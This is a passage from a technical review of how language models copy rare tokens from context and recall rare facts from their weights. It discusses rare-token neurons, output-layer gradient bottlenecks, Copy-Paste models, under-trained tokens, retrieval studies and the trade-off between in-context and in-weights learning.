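The plateau neurons act together somewhat more than random ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that they do not cluster, because the difference in modularity was statistically significant only in Pythia 2.8B. This is a weak basis for the conclusion, since the plateau neurons had higher modularity in all five models, and about twice as high in most.

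Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, gives better support for it. In Pythia-410M and the largest GPT-2, with a modularity score that treats positive and negative correlations separately, plateau neurons scored between 0.03 and 0.11 and random ones 0.04 and 0.09. None of the differences was significant. (Both papers describe the neurons as "spatially distributed", but the neurons in a feed-forward layer have no spatial arrangement. The scores only concern which neurons are active together.)

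The studies also found no attention heads dedicated to bringing rare tokens to these neurons. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens had a correlation of 0.89. In the largest GPT-2, removing the head with the most influence on the plateau neurons lowered their activation by 8.2%, compared with 7.4% for a random head and 45.3% for all the heads in a layer.

Copying heads may still be important for rare tokens. *Distributed Specialization* examined only the heads in the last two layers, and copying heads can be in much earlier layers. The test would also miss a head that adds directly to a token's logit without changing the activation of any neuron in the last layer.

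### Copying, recall or neither

The measure used to identify rare-token neurons takes the absolute change in loss, so a neuron that makes every rare token less likely scores as high as one that makes them more likely. A high score therefore doesn't show that a neuron helps the model predict rare tokens, although the name suggests this. *Emergent Specialization* distinguishes boosting from suppressing neurons but includes both in the group. Some of the plateau neurons may well be token-frequency neurons that lower the logits of rare tokens whenever the model is unsure.

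Averaging over many different rare tokens also favours neurons with general effects. A neuron that detects "Avada" and promotes "Kedavra" might be crucial for that pair, but its score will be close to zero if the pair isn't among the 25,088 sampled tokens. So the method is poorly suited to finding neurons that recall particular rare associations.

Part of the difference between rare and common tokens follows from the loss function. Lowering a token's logit by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01 if the token had a probability of 0.9, and by about 0.1 if it had a probability of 0.01. A neuron with the same effect on both logits therefore looks ten times as influential on the token the model predicts badly. This probably raises the whole curve for rare tokens, but wouldn't produce a plateau at the top by itself.

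The definition of "rare" also varies between studies. *Emergent Specialization* used correctly spelled English words in the lower half of the frequency distribution. *Distributed Specialization* used tokens below the 15th percentile, excluding the very rarest, which gave erratic results. The plateau appeared under both definitions, which is reassuring, but the second study's results don't cover the tokens hardest to predict.

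Most importantly for copying and recall, none of the three studies separated first mentions from repeats, so the first and second "Bergey" would go into the same average. A neuron in the last feed-forward layer reads the residual stream after nearly all the attention heads have written to it, so it could be reinforcing a copied token, supplying a recalled one, or adjusting confidence in either. Liu describes the findings as correlational and lists causal tests of the plateau neurons as future work.

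### The output layer as a bottleneck in training

The output layer may also make copying harder to learn. Its input is much narrower than the vocabulary. In the smallest model that Godey and Artzi trained, which has 135 million weights, the layer computes 49,152 logits from 576 numbers. This limits which probability distributions the model can express, although researchers disagree about how much that matters in practice.

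The output layer also affects learning. The loss produces a gradient with one entry per vocabulary token, equal to $p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v=y]$. To reach the rest of the network, this gradient passes back through the output layer, which reduces its 49,152 entries to 576. In an earlier 2026 paper, *Lost in Backpropagation*, the same two researchers argued that this reduction discards most of the training signal, about as much as a random matrix of the same shape would. In the 135M model, they measured a drop of over 99% in the gradient's norm.

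The calculation is correct, because the discarded part corresponds to changes in the logits that no change in $h$ could produce. Whether losing it hurts learning is therefore an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from a very simple copying task.

In the SpamLang task, each sequence is a single symbol repeated. After the first symbol, the model only has to predict the same one again, and it doesn't need to search for the answer because every earlier position holds it. Godey and Artzi trained 135M-parameter models with vocabularies from 8,000 to 512,000 symbols. The standard transformer did worse as the vocabulary grew, and at 512,000 symbols its accuracy was only 34%.

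Weights that solve the task exist, but training failed to find them, so having too few dimensions can't explain the failure. If 512,000 output vectors of length one pointed in random directions in 576 dimensions, each symbol's vector would have a dot product of 1 with itself and at most around 0.21 with any other. Multiplying these scores by 20 would give the right symbol a probability above 0.99.

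Every symbol in SpamLang is also rare, appearing in only about one in 512,000 sequences. A larger vocabulary gives the model fewer chances to train each symbol's vectors, which could slow learning even without a gradient bottleneck. Godey and Artzi's alternative model helps separate the effect of rarity from that of the bottleneck, because it has to learn the same symbols from the same kind of data.

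### Copy-Paste models

The alternative, the Copy-Paste Language Model, has a second output head that chooses a position in the context instead of a token in the vocabulary. From the final vectors at the current position $t$ and all positions so far, it computes attention weights $\alpha_t(\tau)$, and it gives each token the total weight of the positions that hold it:

$$p_{\text{CP}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t:\; x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau).$$

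The model then mixes this with the ordinary prediction $p_{\text{LM}}$:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t\,p_{\text{CP}}(v), \qquad \lambda_t = c_t\,(1 - s_t).$$

The gate $c_t$ is the probability that the ordinary output layer gives to an extra "copy" entry in its vocabulary. The other term, $s_t$, is the attention that the copying head puts on a dummy position called a sink, which lets the model return to the ordinary prediction if nothing in the context is worth copying. Godey and Artzi trained the whole model with the usual next-token loss, without explicit supervision on when to copy.

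Mixing probabilities can make a rare token likely even when adding to its logit would not. In the earlier bistro example, the induction head's logit boost made "Ber" likely, but the same boost would have left a token with a much lower starting probability unlikely. Suppose instead that a Copy-Paste model has $\lambda_t = 0.7$ and puts 80% of its copying attention on "Ber". The probability of "Ber" is then at least $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, whatever the ordinary output layer predicted, though the token's base frequency can still affect the gate and the match.

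The idea comes from pointer networks, which Vinyals and colleagues introduced in 2015 to let a network select items from its input. Researchers soon combined them with an ordinary vocabulary output, largely to handle rare words in recurrent and sequence-to-sequence models. Pointer networks mostly fell out of use once transformers came to dominate language modelling, because self-attention can already retrieve any earlier token.

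On SpamLang, the Copy-Paste model solved the task at every vocabulary size. The same symbols were just as rare for this model, so rarity alone can't have made the task unlearnable. Its job is easier, though, because it never has to produce a symbol through that symbol's own output vector.

Godey and Artzi also tested larger models on random tokens followed by an exact repeat. When each half was 1,024 tokens long, a standard model with 1.7 billion weights and full attention had an average loss of 13.8 nats on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 nats from a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The Copy-Paste version predicted the repeated half almost perfectly, although it had only 4 induction heads in its attention layers on short sequences, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models.

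A model that favors common tokens can have a higher loss than a uniform guess on random tokens, which are mostly rare because most vocabulary entries are rare. If token frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, predicting from base rates alone would give a loss of about 12.2 nats per random token. The standard model evidently stopped copying at this distance and instead made predictions suited to ordinary text.

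The standard model can still copy across a distance of 1,000 tokens in some cases. In another test, the researchers hid a seven-digit number in filler text and asked for it at the end, and the same model found it close to 100% of the time at every depth in contexts of up to about 4,000 tokens. Digits are common tokens, and the number followed a distinctive phrase. Long-distance copying seems to become unreliable when both the tokens and their surroundings are unfamiliar.

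### Where the improvement comes from

The copying head improves predictions modestly on ordinary text. In the 135M model with full attention, it lowered the loss from 2.794 to 2.763 nats per token. Predictions also improved when the copy gate was close to zero, so the copying head must have changed how the rest of the network trained.

To test this, Godey and Artzi stopped the copying head from sending gradients back into the network. The head still worked as an output, but about three-quarters of the improvement disappeared. They took this as evidence that the head helps mainly by providing a second path for the training signal. But the intervention also prevented the network from shaping its vectors to suit the copying head, so the improvement may have shrunk because the head was worse at finding the right position.

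They also trained models on bytes instead of tokens. These models have 576 dimensions for a vocabulary of only 257 entries, so the output layer discards nothing and the copying head should have no bottleneck to relieve. The model kept using the head, but it brought no gain. The loss was 0.6908 nats per byte without the head and 0.6918 with it.

This fits the bottleneck explanation, but the experiment can't distinguish it from another one. A model that reads bytes has hardly any rare tokens, because even an unusual surname consists of common letters. If the copying head helped mainly with rare tokens, it would also help little here. A context of 2,048 bytes also holds less text than one of 2,048 tokens, so fewer names will recur within it.

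Copying seems to help more with unfamiliar text. Both 135M models were trained only on English, and the copying head improved perplexity by about 2% on English web text but by 14% to 22% on French, German, Italian, Chinese and Arabic. Godey and Artzi suggest that copying becomes more valuable when a model can predict less from its weights. They did not break the results down by token frequency, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rare tokens.

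Adding a copying mechanism to an already trained model doesn't have the same effect. When a neural cache, a descendant of the cache models of the 1990s, was added to trained 1.7B-parameter transformers, the best weight found for it in tuning was at most 0.2%, and perplexity barely changed.

### Tokens that a model cannot repeat

Some tokens are so rare in training that a model can't reliably copy them even when they appear in the prompt. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), a single token in the GPT-2 vocabulary.

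Such tokens exist because developers usually build the tokeniser separately from the model, often from different text. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, merges frequent pairs of pieces into longer ones and keeps the intermediate pieces. The GPT-2 vocabulary contains " TheNitromeFan", a username, and the intermediate piece " TheNitrome". Text that contains the full name uses the longer token, so the shorter one rarely appears. A single odd document can also create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several entries in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for code, to one file with a long run of placeholder Latin.

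They searched for these tokens in about two dozen open models. First they ranked the vocabulary by signs of weak training in the weights. In models with separate input and output vectors, they used the length of the input vector, because a token that never occurs in training gets no useful updates, and many training set-ups gradually shrink its vector towards zero. Then they tested the most suspicious 2% with three prompts that practically force a model to repeat the token. One prompt describes a device that "repeats its input exactly", gives many identical examples, and stops just before the next output. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on all three prompts.

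| Model | Vocabulary size | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| Llama2 7B | 32,000 | 20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| Llama3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 |

The number was typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. It was low for GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokeniser and the model on the same data, and higher for GPT-J, which reused the GPT-2 tokeniser with different data.

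These prompts are nearly ideal for an induction head because they repeat the answer many times nearby. The failures confirm that copying needs well-trained input and output vectors. If the output vector has only moved away from $h$, the token's logit may stay far below the others even when the head copies it. The output side alone can block copying. Jamba, a model that combines attention with a recurrent design, had clearly been trained on its text-opening marker, but the highest probability it gave to producing this marker was about one in a hundred million.

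Still, the failures are confined to the extreme end of the frequency range. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens in OLMo v1.7, only 191 failed. The other 99.6%, which must include many rare tokens, reached a probability of at least 1% on one of the prompts. That threshold is low, and passing it doesn't show that the model copies rare tokens as well as common ones or could copy them after a single earlier mention.

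A model can often handle the same string if it arrives as different tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *GlitchPatch* by replacing each problematic token in the input with a sequence of well-trained tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model's weights. For each problematic token, they searched for the sequence that worked best in test prompts. Across ten models, this repaired 85.10% of the tokens on average. On a sample of these tokens in five models, accuracy at copying text word for word rose from 39.5% to 65.7%.

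Their definition of a problem token is much broader than Land and Bartolo's. It covers any token that the model fails to repeat, fails to spell or whose characters it fails to count, and 12% to 20% of the vocabulary met it. A model may fail to count the letters even in a token that it has seen very often. But the repair rate was still 82.2% among only the tokens that models failed to repeat.

So in most of these cases, the model could copy the string once it was no longer encoded as the badly trained token. How the text is split also matters. In the three models where Tang and colleagues tried undoing the last merge in the tokeniser, this repaired only 38% to 44% of the tokens, while searching for the best sequence repaired 85% to 89%.

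## Measuring copying and recall against training frequency

Most rare tokens and pairs fall somewhere between barely trained vocabulary entries and pairs as common as "of the". To see how copying and recall change over this range, researchers count how often an association occurred in the training data and sort a model's predictions by that count. For copying, the association is a bigram that recurs in the context, while for recall it is a fact, counted by the number of training documents from which the model could have learned it.

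### Repeated bigrams in the Pile

In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues call a token an associative-recall hit if it completes a bigram that appeared earlier in the context but at most 1,250 times in training. These hits make up 6.4% of Pile tokens. "Recall" here means recall from the context, so hits test copying, not parametric recall. Most of their models trained on 10 billion tokens, so the limit is one occurrence per eight million tokens. It excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can complete from its weights whether or not they appeared earlier in the context.

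The researchers compared transformers with models that use gated convolutions instead of attention, including H3, Hyena and RWKV. The table lists their perplexities, where lower is better.

| Model | Weights | All tokens | Hits | Other tokens | Share of the gap due to hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 125M | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 | |
| H3 | 168M | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88.4% |
| Hyena | 158M | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% |
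| RWKV | 169M | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 | 100% |
| Transformer | 1.4B | 8.19 | 1.91 | 9.86 | |
| Hyena | 1.4B | 9.65 | 3.43 | 11.01 | 40.3% |

A perplexity of 2.16 means the small transformer gave the right token a probability of 0.46 (geometric mean). Hyena's perplexity of 5.00 corresponds to a probability of 0.20. Hyena did slightly better on the other tokens, perhaps only because it has more weights.

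To compute the last column, Arora and colleagues multiplied the extra loss on hits by the share of tokens that are hits, $p_H$, and divided by the extra loss on all tokens:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p_H\,(\ell_H - \ell_H^{\text{att}})}{\ell - \ell^{\text{att}}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is a model's average loss, $\ell_H$ is its average loss on hits, and "att" marks the transformer. The smaller Hyena model's average loss on hits is 0.84 nats higher than the transformer's, which adds 0.054 nats to its average loss over all tokens. The total gap between the two models is only 0.052 nats, so the share comes out slightly above 1, and the researchers cap it at 100%. Across H3, Hyena and RWKV at three sizes, from about 70 to 360 million weights, the share averages 82% and ranges from 58% to 100%.

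The share was much lower, at 40.3%, for the 1.4-billion-parameter models, which trained on 50 billion tokens. Hyena was still worse on hits, but it was now clearly worse on other tokens too. Judging from the perplexities, hits made up about 11% of tokens here, so the 40.3% is not strictly comparable with the other shares. The 82% therefore describes small models and shouldn't be taken as a constant.

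The transformer predicts rare pairs much better than other tokens partly because a token counts as a hit only if it also followed the previous token earlier in the text. In the *Harry Potter* example, the first "Potter" after "Mrs" goes into the other group. A model that copied indiscriminately would do very well on hits but make mistakes on other tokens. Performance on hits therefore measures how well a model copies when copying is correct, but not how well it judges when to copy.

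The count is also only a rough guide to what the model has learned in its weights. A pair that occurred 500 times can be a hit even if the model has learned it. The definition also excludes copying that doesn't involve a repeated bigram, as in the "John and Mary" sentence, where the token before "John" changes between mentions. Nor does it count looser kinds of recall from context. Arora and colleagues give the example of a text about someone who can't afford an iPhone and buys an Android phone instead. A model might predict that it was much "cheaper" because it has picked up the topic of cost.

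### Why the gap sits on the rarest pairs

Both kinds of model can store pairs that are common in training in their weights, so a model that copies badly loses little on them. Recall of rare pairs is unreliable because other stored pairs interfere, and the earlier mention may be the only usable source. At around 350 million weights, Hyena and RWKV had perplexities about 1.85 points higher than the transformer's on hits overall, and 12.0 and 13.2 points higher on repeated bigrams that had occurred exactly once in training. Perplexity exaggerates differences between poor predictions because it is exponential in the loss, but the gap clearly widens as pairs become rarer.

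The architectures differ in how they move information between positions. A convolution adds up earlier vectors with a fixed filter:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \ge 0} k_j \odot u_{i-j},$$

where $u_{i-j}$ is the vector $j$ positions back, $k_j$ is the part of the filter for that distance, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The filter doesn't change with the text. Gating then multiplies the result by another vector computed from the input. To copy the second "Ber", the filter would have to carry information forward by exactly the right distance, more than 700 tokens, and the next repeated name would need a different distance. Attention finds the match by comparing tokens, so the distance can vary freely.

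Earlier tests had not revealed this weakness because they required only one lookup per sequence and used vocabularies of fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues designed a harder task with many lookups per sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Two-layer attention models solved it with 64 dimensions for every sequence length from 64 to 512. Gated convolutions needed at least as many dimensions as the sequence had tokens to reach 90% accuracy.

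The models also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that attention to repeated tokens causes the gap in real text. To test whether it does, the researchers added three attention layers to a simple convolution model and restricted the positions where those layers could act. With 354 million weights and no attention, the convolution model had a perplexity of 5.98 on hits. Attention only at tokens that had already occurred in the context reduced this to 2.35, close to the transformer's 1.98, while attention at random positions gave 6.17. In a smaller model, attention at random positions reduced perplexity from 8.68 to 5.33, but attention at repeated tokens reduced it to 2.70.

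The intervention is strong evidence for attention, but not for induction heads in particular. The added layers could also contain name mover heads, heads that copy whole words, or heads that gather information for recall. Induction heads are the natural explanation for hits because they complete repeated bigrams, but Arora and colleagues did not test this by removing individual heads.

Larger models did not copy much better. The loss on hits fell from 0.88 nats in the 73-million-parameter transformer to 0.65 in the 1.4-billion-parameter one, while the loss on other tokens fell from 2.69 to 2.29. The larger model also had five times as much training data. The smallest transformer still had a lower perplexity on hits than the 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena, at 2.41 against 3.43. The researchers suggest that larger models memorise more bigrams without becoming much better at using the context.

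They also tested two openly available models with 7 billion weights on random token pairs scattered through 1,024 tokens. As the number of pairs rose from 16 to 256, RWKV became steadily worse at completing repeated pairs, while Llama 2, a transformer, did not.

### Copying over longer distances

In *Just read twice*, Arora and colleagues sorted repeated rare bigrams by training frequency and by how far back the earlier occurrence was. They compared recurrent models, which have a fixed-size state. Mamba and Based read from left to right, so they must select what to store before processing the later text that repeats it. Their own model, JRT-RNN, first processes part of the text with access to all of that part at once.

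JRT-RNN predicted rare repeated bigrams better than the other two models, and its advantage grew with distance. It did worse on rare bigrams that had not occurred in the context, which the researchers attribute to its training computing a loss on only 65% as many tokens as the other models' training. That the same model copied better but recalled worse supports treating the two groups of tokens as tests of different abilities. The comparison excludes transformers, so it provides little evidence about how distance affects full attention. Godey and Artzi's experiment with random tokens showed that full attention can also fail over long distances.

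The same study also allows a comparison of copying and recall, because its tasks differ in how useful the weights are. A transformer and a Mamba model, each with 1.3 billion weights, were trained on the same 50 billion tokens. On FDA, a task that requires finding specified values in a document, the transformer scored 83.7% and Mamba 41.9%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with accompanying documents, they scored 56.6% and 54.9%. The difference on TriviaQA was probably small because both models could recall many answers from their weights, though the two tasks' documents also differ in length and structure.

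### Recall by the number of documents

For recall, counting single tokens isn't enough. Training data may mention Dante and Florence often without stating that Dante was born in Florence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) therefore counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. To find these documents, they searched 2.1 terabytes of training data with a program that links names in text to entries in a knowledge base. They then tested the models on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another standard question set, without providing any supporting text.

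BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around ten relevant training documents, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. GPT-Neo models showed the same trend.

Documents that mention both names don't always state the fact. In a sample of 300, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. The number of documents mentioning both names still explained accuracy better than the number mentioning either one. When a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number mentioning either one alone no longer predicted accuracy.

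Questions about rare facts could also be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with human annotators who could see the relevant text, and found that they were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This rules out the questions being harder to understand, but the facts may still be harder to learn.

Their best evidence comes from retraining. They grouped questions by number of relevant documents, chose 100 from each group, and deleted all the documents relevant to those questions from C4, a web corpus. They then trained one model with 4.8 billion weights on the full corpus and another on the remaining 70% or so. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions with few, because the model trained on the full corpus already got most of them wrong. The experiment shows that relevant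 documents cause the recall of common facts, but it can't measure how much a few mentions contribute.

Larger models did better on rare facts too. Accuracy on Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose in proportion to the logarithm of BLOOM's size. By extending this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to match people or a strong system trained for the task. Their paper gives one quadrillion weights in the introduction and more than one quintillion in the detailed analysis. Both figures are very long extrapolations, because the BLOOM models span a factor of about 300 in size and the estimates are thousands to millions of times larger than the biggest of them. The trend also doesn't show how models with better training data or longer training would perform.

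Adding another web corpus may not help much, because the corpora cover the same facts with similar frequency. The document counts for TriviaQA questions had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 across the study's five corpora.

### Recall by popularity

Counting documents takes a lot of computation and requires access to the training data. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used monthly Wikipedia page views of a question's subject. Their dataset, PopQA, has 14,000 questions about 16 kinds of relation, such as who directed a film or where someone was born.

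GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models mainly did better on popular subjects. Mallen and colleagues conclude that size hardly helps with rare facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues call it highly beneficial. Their results differ less than their conclusions, because in both studies the gains on rare facts were small relative to the increase in model size. Subjects with few page views may also have fewer relevant documents than the 100 that Kandpal and colleagues set as their limit.

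Popularity is a weaker measure than a document count because popular people and places differ from obscure ones in other ways. For example, texts about popular subjects state the same fact in more varied wording and are more likely to mention related facts that help a model guess. Page views also change over time, and a model's training data may be years older.

A model can answer some questions without recalling stored facts about the subject, so a correct answer about an obscure subject isn't always evidence of recall. A person's name gives clues to their nationality, and "red" is a good guess for a colour. For questions about which country a place is in, accuracy was high and unrelated to popularity. Accuracy was most strongly related to popularity for facts that are hard to guess, such as the director of a film.

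Like the CounterFact experiments, both studies mostly test rare associations rather than rare answers. For example, a question about an obscure painter can have a common answer, such as "Florence".

### When a passage helps and when it misleads

Each study also supplied text that might contain the answer, so the model could take it from the context. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia passage of about 300 words surrounding the correct answer. Accuracy rose dramatically, especially for rare facts. With the passage, the models did better on questions that had fewer relevant documents in the training data, as people had.

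In practice, a search program has to find the passage first. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 one paragraph found by the search program Contriever. The table divides the PopQA questions by whether GPT-3 answered correctly with and without this paragraph. The figures in brackets are the share of each group's questions for which the paragraph contained the answer.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
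|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% (83%) | 10% (14%) |
| Wrong without it | 17% (88%) | 49% (11%) |

The paragraph helped with 17% of questions and hurt with 10%, a net gain of 7 percentage points. It raised accuracy from roughly 51% to 84% on the 42% or so of questions where it contained the answer, and lowered accuracy from roughly 22% to 10% on the rest.

Retrieval helped mainly with unpopular subjects and could hurt with popular ones, because an irrelevant paragraph does most harm when the weights already hold the answer. For the 4,000 least popular subjects, even a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights did better with retrieved text than GPT-3 did without it. Mallen and colleagues therefore built a system that retrieved text only if the subject's popularity was below a threshold, set separately for each relation. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than any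 system that used the same method for every question. For popular subjects, this version prompted GPT-3 to generate a background passage without retrieval before answering.

Answering from a passage is a broader skill than completing a repeated bigram, because the question and the passage may use different words, and the model then has to find the answer by its meaning. These results show that having the answer in the context helps, but they don't show that induction heads retrieve it.

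### Entities that occur once in training

GPT-3 and BLOOM are long out of date, and outsiders can't repeat the document counts for most of today's leading models because the training data is not public. OLMo 2 is an exception, since its developers released all its training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched this data for exact matches of entity names and compared questions about frequent entities with questions about entities that occurred only once.

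Another language model wrote the multiple-choice questions from passages in the training data. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. The table shows accuracy with no example questions in the prompt and with five.

| OLMo 2 model | Frequent entities, no examples | Entities seen once, no examples | Frequent entities, five examples | Entities seen once, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% | 88.8% | 63.3% |
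| 13B | 87.7% | 60.9% | 85.8% | 64.3% |
| 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% | 92.1% | 67.7% |

The effect of frequency evidently persists in newer models. Larger models are more accurate on rare entities, but much of this gain seems to come from making better use of information the model already stores. Without examples, accuracy on rare entities rose by almost 15 points from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 6 points for frequent ones. Five examples raised the smallest model's accuracy on rare entities by nearly 10 points, although they contained no information about those entities. With examples, the difference between the smallest and largest models shrank to about 4 points.

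Ye and colleagues go further and argue that the models have encoded many rare facts that they fail to express. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal vectors to predict whether an answer was correct. For the 7-billion-parameter model and entities seen once, the classifier scored 84%, while the model itself answered 54% of the questions correctly. But these figures aren't directly comparable, because detecting that an answer is probably wrong doesn't require knowing the right one. The classifier also scored slightly lower for frequent entities, at 82%, although the model answered far more of those questions correctly. If the classifier's score measured how well the model had stored the facts, it would probably be higher for frequent entities.

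It is also hard to tell how much the models learned from one mention. They scored between 33% and 44% on questions about events after the training data ended, even though the researchers had removed every question that any of the three models answered correctly in an open-ended form. Random guessing would score 25%, so clues in the questions must help. Models would probably also score above 25% on entities they had never seen, though news events and obscure entities may not be equally easy to guess. Exact matching can also miss other spellings of a name, so some entities counted as occurring once may have occurred more often.

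The multiple-choice format makes this test easier than the 2022 tests because the correct answer is in the prompt and the model only has to select it. A model might select a rare surname correctly but fail to produce it when the prompt doesn't include it.

### Crossing rarity, repetition and ablation

Studies of copying and recall have each varied some of the relevant factors. Arora and colleagues varied how frequent a pair was and whether it had occurred earlier in the context, but did not remove individual heads. Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads but averaged over tokens of all frequencies. Liu and colleagues altered neurons and compared rare tokens with common ones, but did not separate first mentions from repeats. An experiment that varied all these factors in one model could test whether induction heads are especially important for rare tokens.

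OLMo 2 would be a suitable model, because researchers can count tokens and pairs in its training data, and Feucht and colleagues have already identified copying heads in its 7-billion-parameter version. The experiment would need three kinds of target:

- a common token in a common pair
- a common token in a rare pair
- a rare token in a rare pair

Comparing the first two would show the effect of a rare association, and comparing the last two would show the effect of a rare token. For the second comparison, the pairs should be equally rare.

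Each target name would appear in two versions of the same text, one where it has occurred earlier and one where a different name of the same length replaces that earlier occurrence. The distance and the rest of the context would stay the same. The researchers would run both versions through the intact model and again after removing the induction heads. They would also test removing an equal number of random heads and, separately, removing the early feed-forward layers that seem to matter for recall.

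Measuring the heads' effect by the drop in loss can make them look specialised for rare tokens even when they raise the logit of every repeated token equally. Suppose they add 9.6 to each logit. For a token that starts at a probability of one in a million, this reduces the loss by 9.6 nats. For one that starts at 5%, it reduces the loss by only 3.0 nats, because the loss can't fall below zero. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, avoid this problem because they rise by exactly 9.6 in both cases if the other logits stay the same.

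Let $G$ be the increase in the right token's log-odds when the name has occurred earlier. The part of this gain that depends on induction heads is

$$D = G_{\text{intact}} - G_{\text{ablated}}.$$

If $D$ is about the same for all three kinds of target, induction heads copy rare and common tokens equally strongly, but predictions of rare tokens depend on them more. If $D$ is smaller for rare tokens than for common tokens in equally rare pairs, that would suggest that poorly trained embeddings or output vectors limit copying. If removing the heads also lowers the log-odds when the name has not occurred earlier, they contribute something other than copying the name.

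Self-repair could make $D$ too small, but researchers could reduce this problem by holding the suppression heads at their original output. Natural text would provide few examples of rare tokens at matching distances, so most prompts would have to be artificial. Researchers would then need a smaller test on real documents to check that the results carry over.

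## How training decides between copying and memorising

When a surname appears twice in a training document, a model can reduce its loss on the second mention by copying the name or by storing it in its weights. Both strategies give the right answer, so the loss on that token doesn't determine which one the model learns. To find out what does, researchers train small transformers on data that allow both strategies and then test each one separately. They call copying "in-context learning" and memorising "in-weights learning".

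### Rare classes and bursty sequences

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 images of each. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model had to predict. Each character was a separate class and kept the same numerical label throughout training.

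In a bursty sequence, three of the eight images belonged to the same class as the query. The model could match the query to one of them and copy its label, or recall the label from earlier sequences. Another three images shared a different class, so the model could not rely on choosing the most frequent label. Non-bursty sequences used randomly drawn classes, so the context seldom contained the answer.

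They then gave the trained model two tests:

- For in-context learning, the context showed four images from each of two new classes, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The weights could not supply the answer, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.
- For in-weights learning, the classes had their usual labels, but the query's class did not appear in the context. Guessing would usually be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

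In-context learning improved and in-weights learning weakened when a larger share of sequences were bursty, and when the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600. Adding classes made each one rarer, but that doesn't fully explain the effect, because the model with 1,600 classes memorised much more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each class. Copying also became stronger when a class could have different labels in different sequences, and when its images varied more. Varied images are harder both to match and to memorise, but the variation evidently hurt memorising more.

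In all these experiments, the model lost one ability as it gained the other. That changed when Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the $x$-th most common class proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$, as in Zipf's law. They rotated and flipped the images to get 12,800 classes. With equal frequencies ($\alpha = 0$), the model copied well but memorised nothing. With $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for words in natural languages, it copied well and also memorised the ten most common classes. Higher exponents eliminated copying. Accuracy on the less common classes stayed at chance in the in-weights test at every exponent.

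The result for rare classes is less surprising than it sounds. With $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of the data, and every class below about rank 1,280 appears less often than it would if all classes were equally frequent, a setting in which the model memorised nothing. "Rare" here means all 12,790 classes outside the top ten, so if each counts equally, a model could memorise the hundred most frequent of them and still score below 1%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how common a class has to be before the model memorises it.

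The in-context test is also limited because it uses new images but only two familiar labels, and compares only those two. It shows that the model can copy after an unfamiliar cue, which is the equivalent of a rare association, but not that it can produce a label it has hardly ever seen.

Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same kind of data, never did better than chance on the in-context test. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that models with a fixed-size state are bad at copying rare pairs.

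### Copying can fade with longer training

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. In-context accuracy rose, peaked and then declined, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased. The decline was not visible in the training loss, which kept falling throughout. This decline is surprising because copying could solve every training sequence.

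Making the model deeper didn't prevent the decline in copying, but having more classes made it more gradual. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the peak considerably and slowed the decline after it, whereas with an exponent of 2 copying never developed. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained the model, but the model then learned little or nothing in its weights. The only way they found to keep both abilities was to stop training at the right time.

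Singh and colleagues suspect that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream. Copying faded more slowly in models with a wider stream. When the training data allowed only one strategy, extra width consistently helped memorising but not copying, so the wider models probably kept copying for longer because the strategies competed less. Penalising only the feed-forward weights also reduced the decline in copying, but penalising only the attention weights did not.

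Memorising wins in the end, and competition doesn't explain why. The researchers conjecture that attention never puts all its weight on the matching position, as in the earlier example where "Ber" received 0.80. Copying would then always leave some loss, which a memorised label can avoid.

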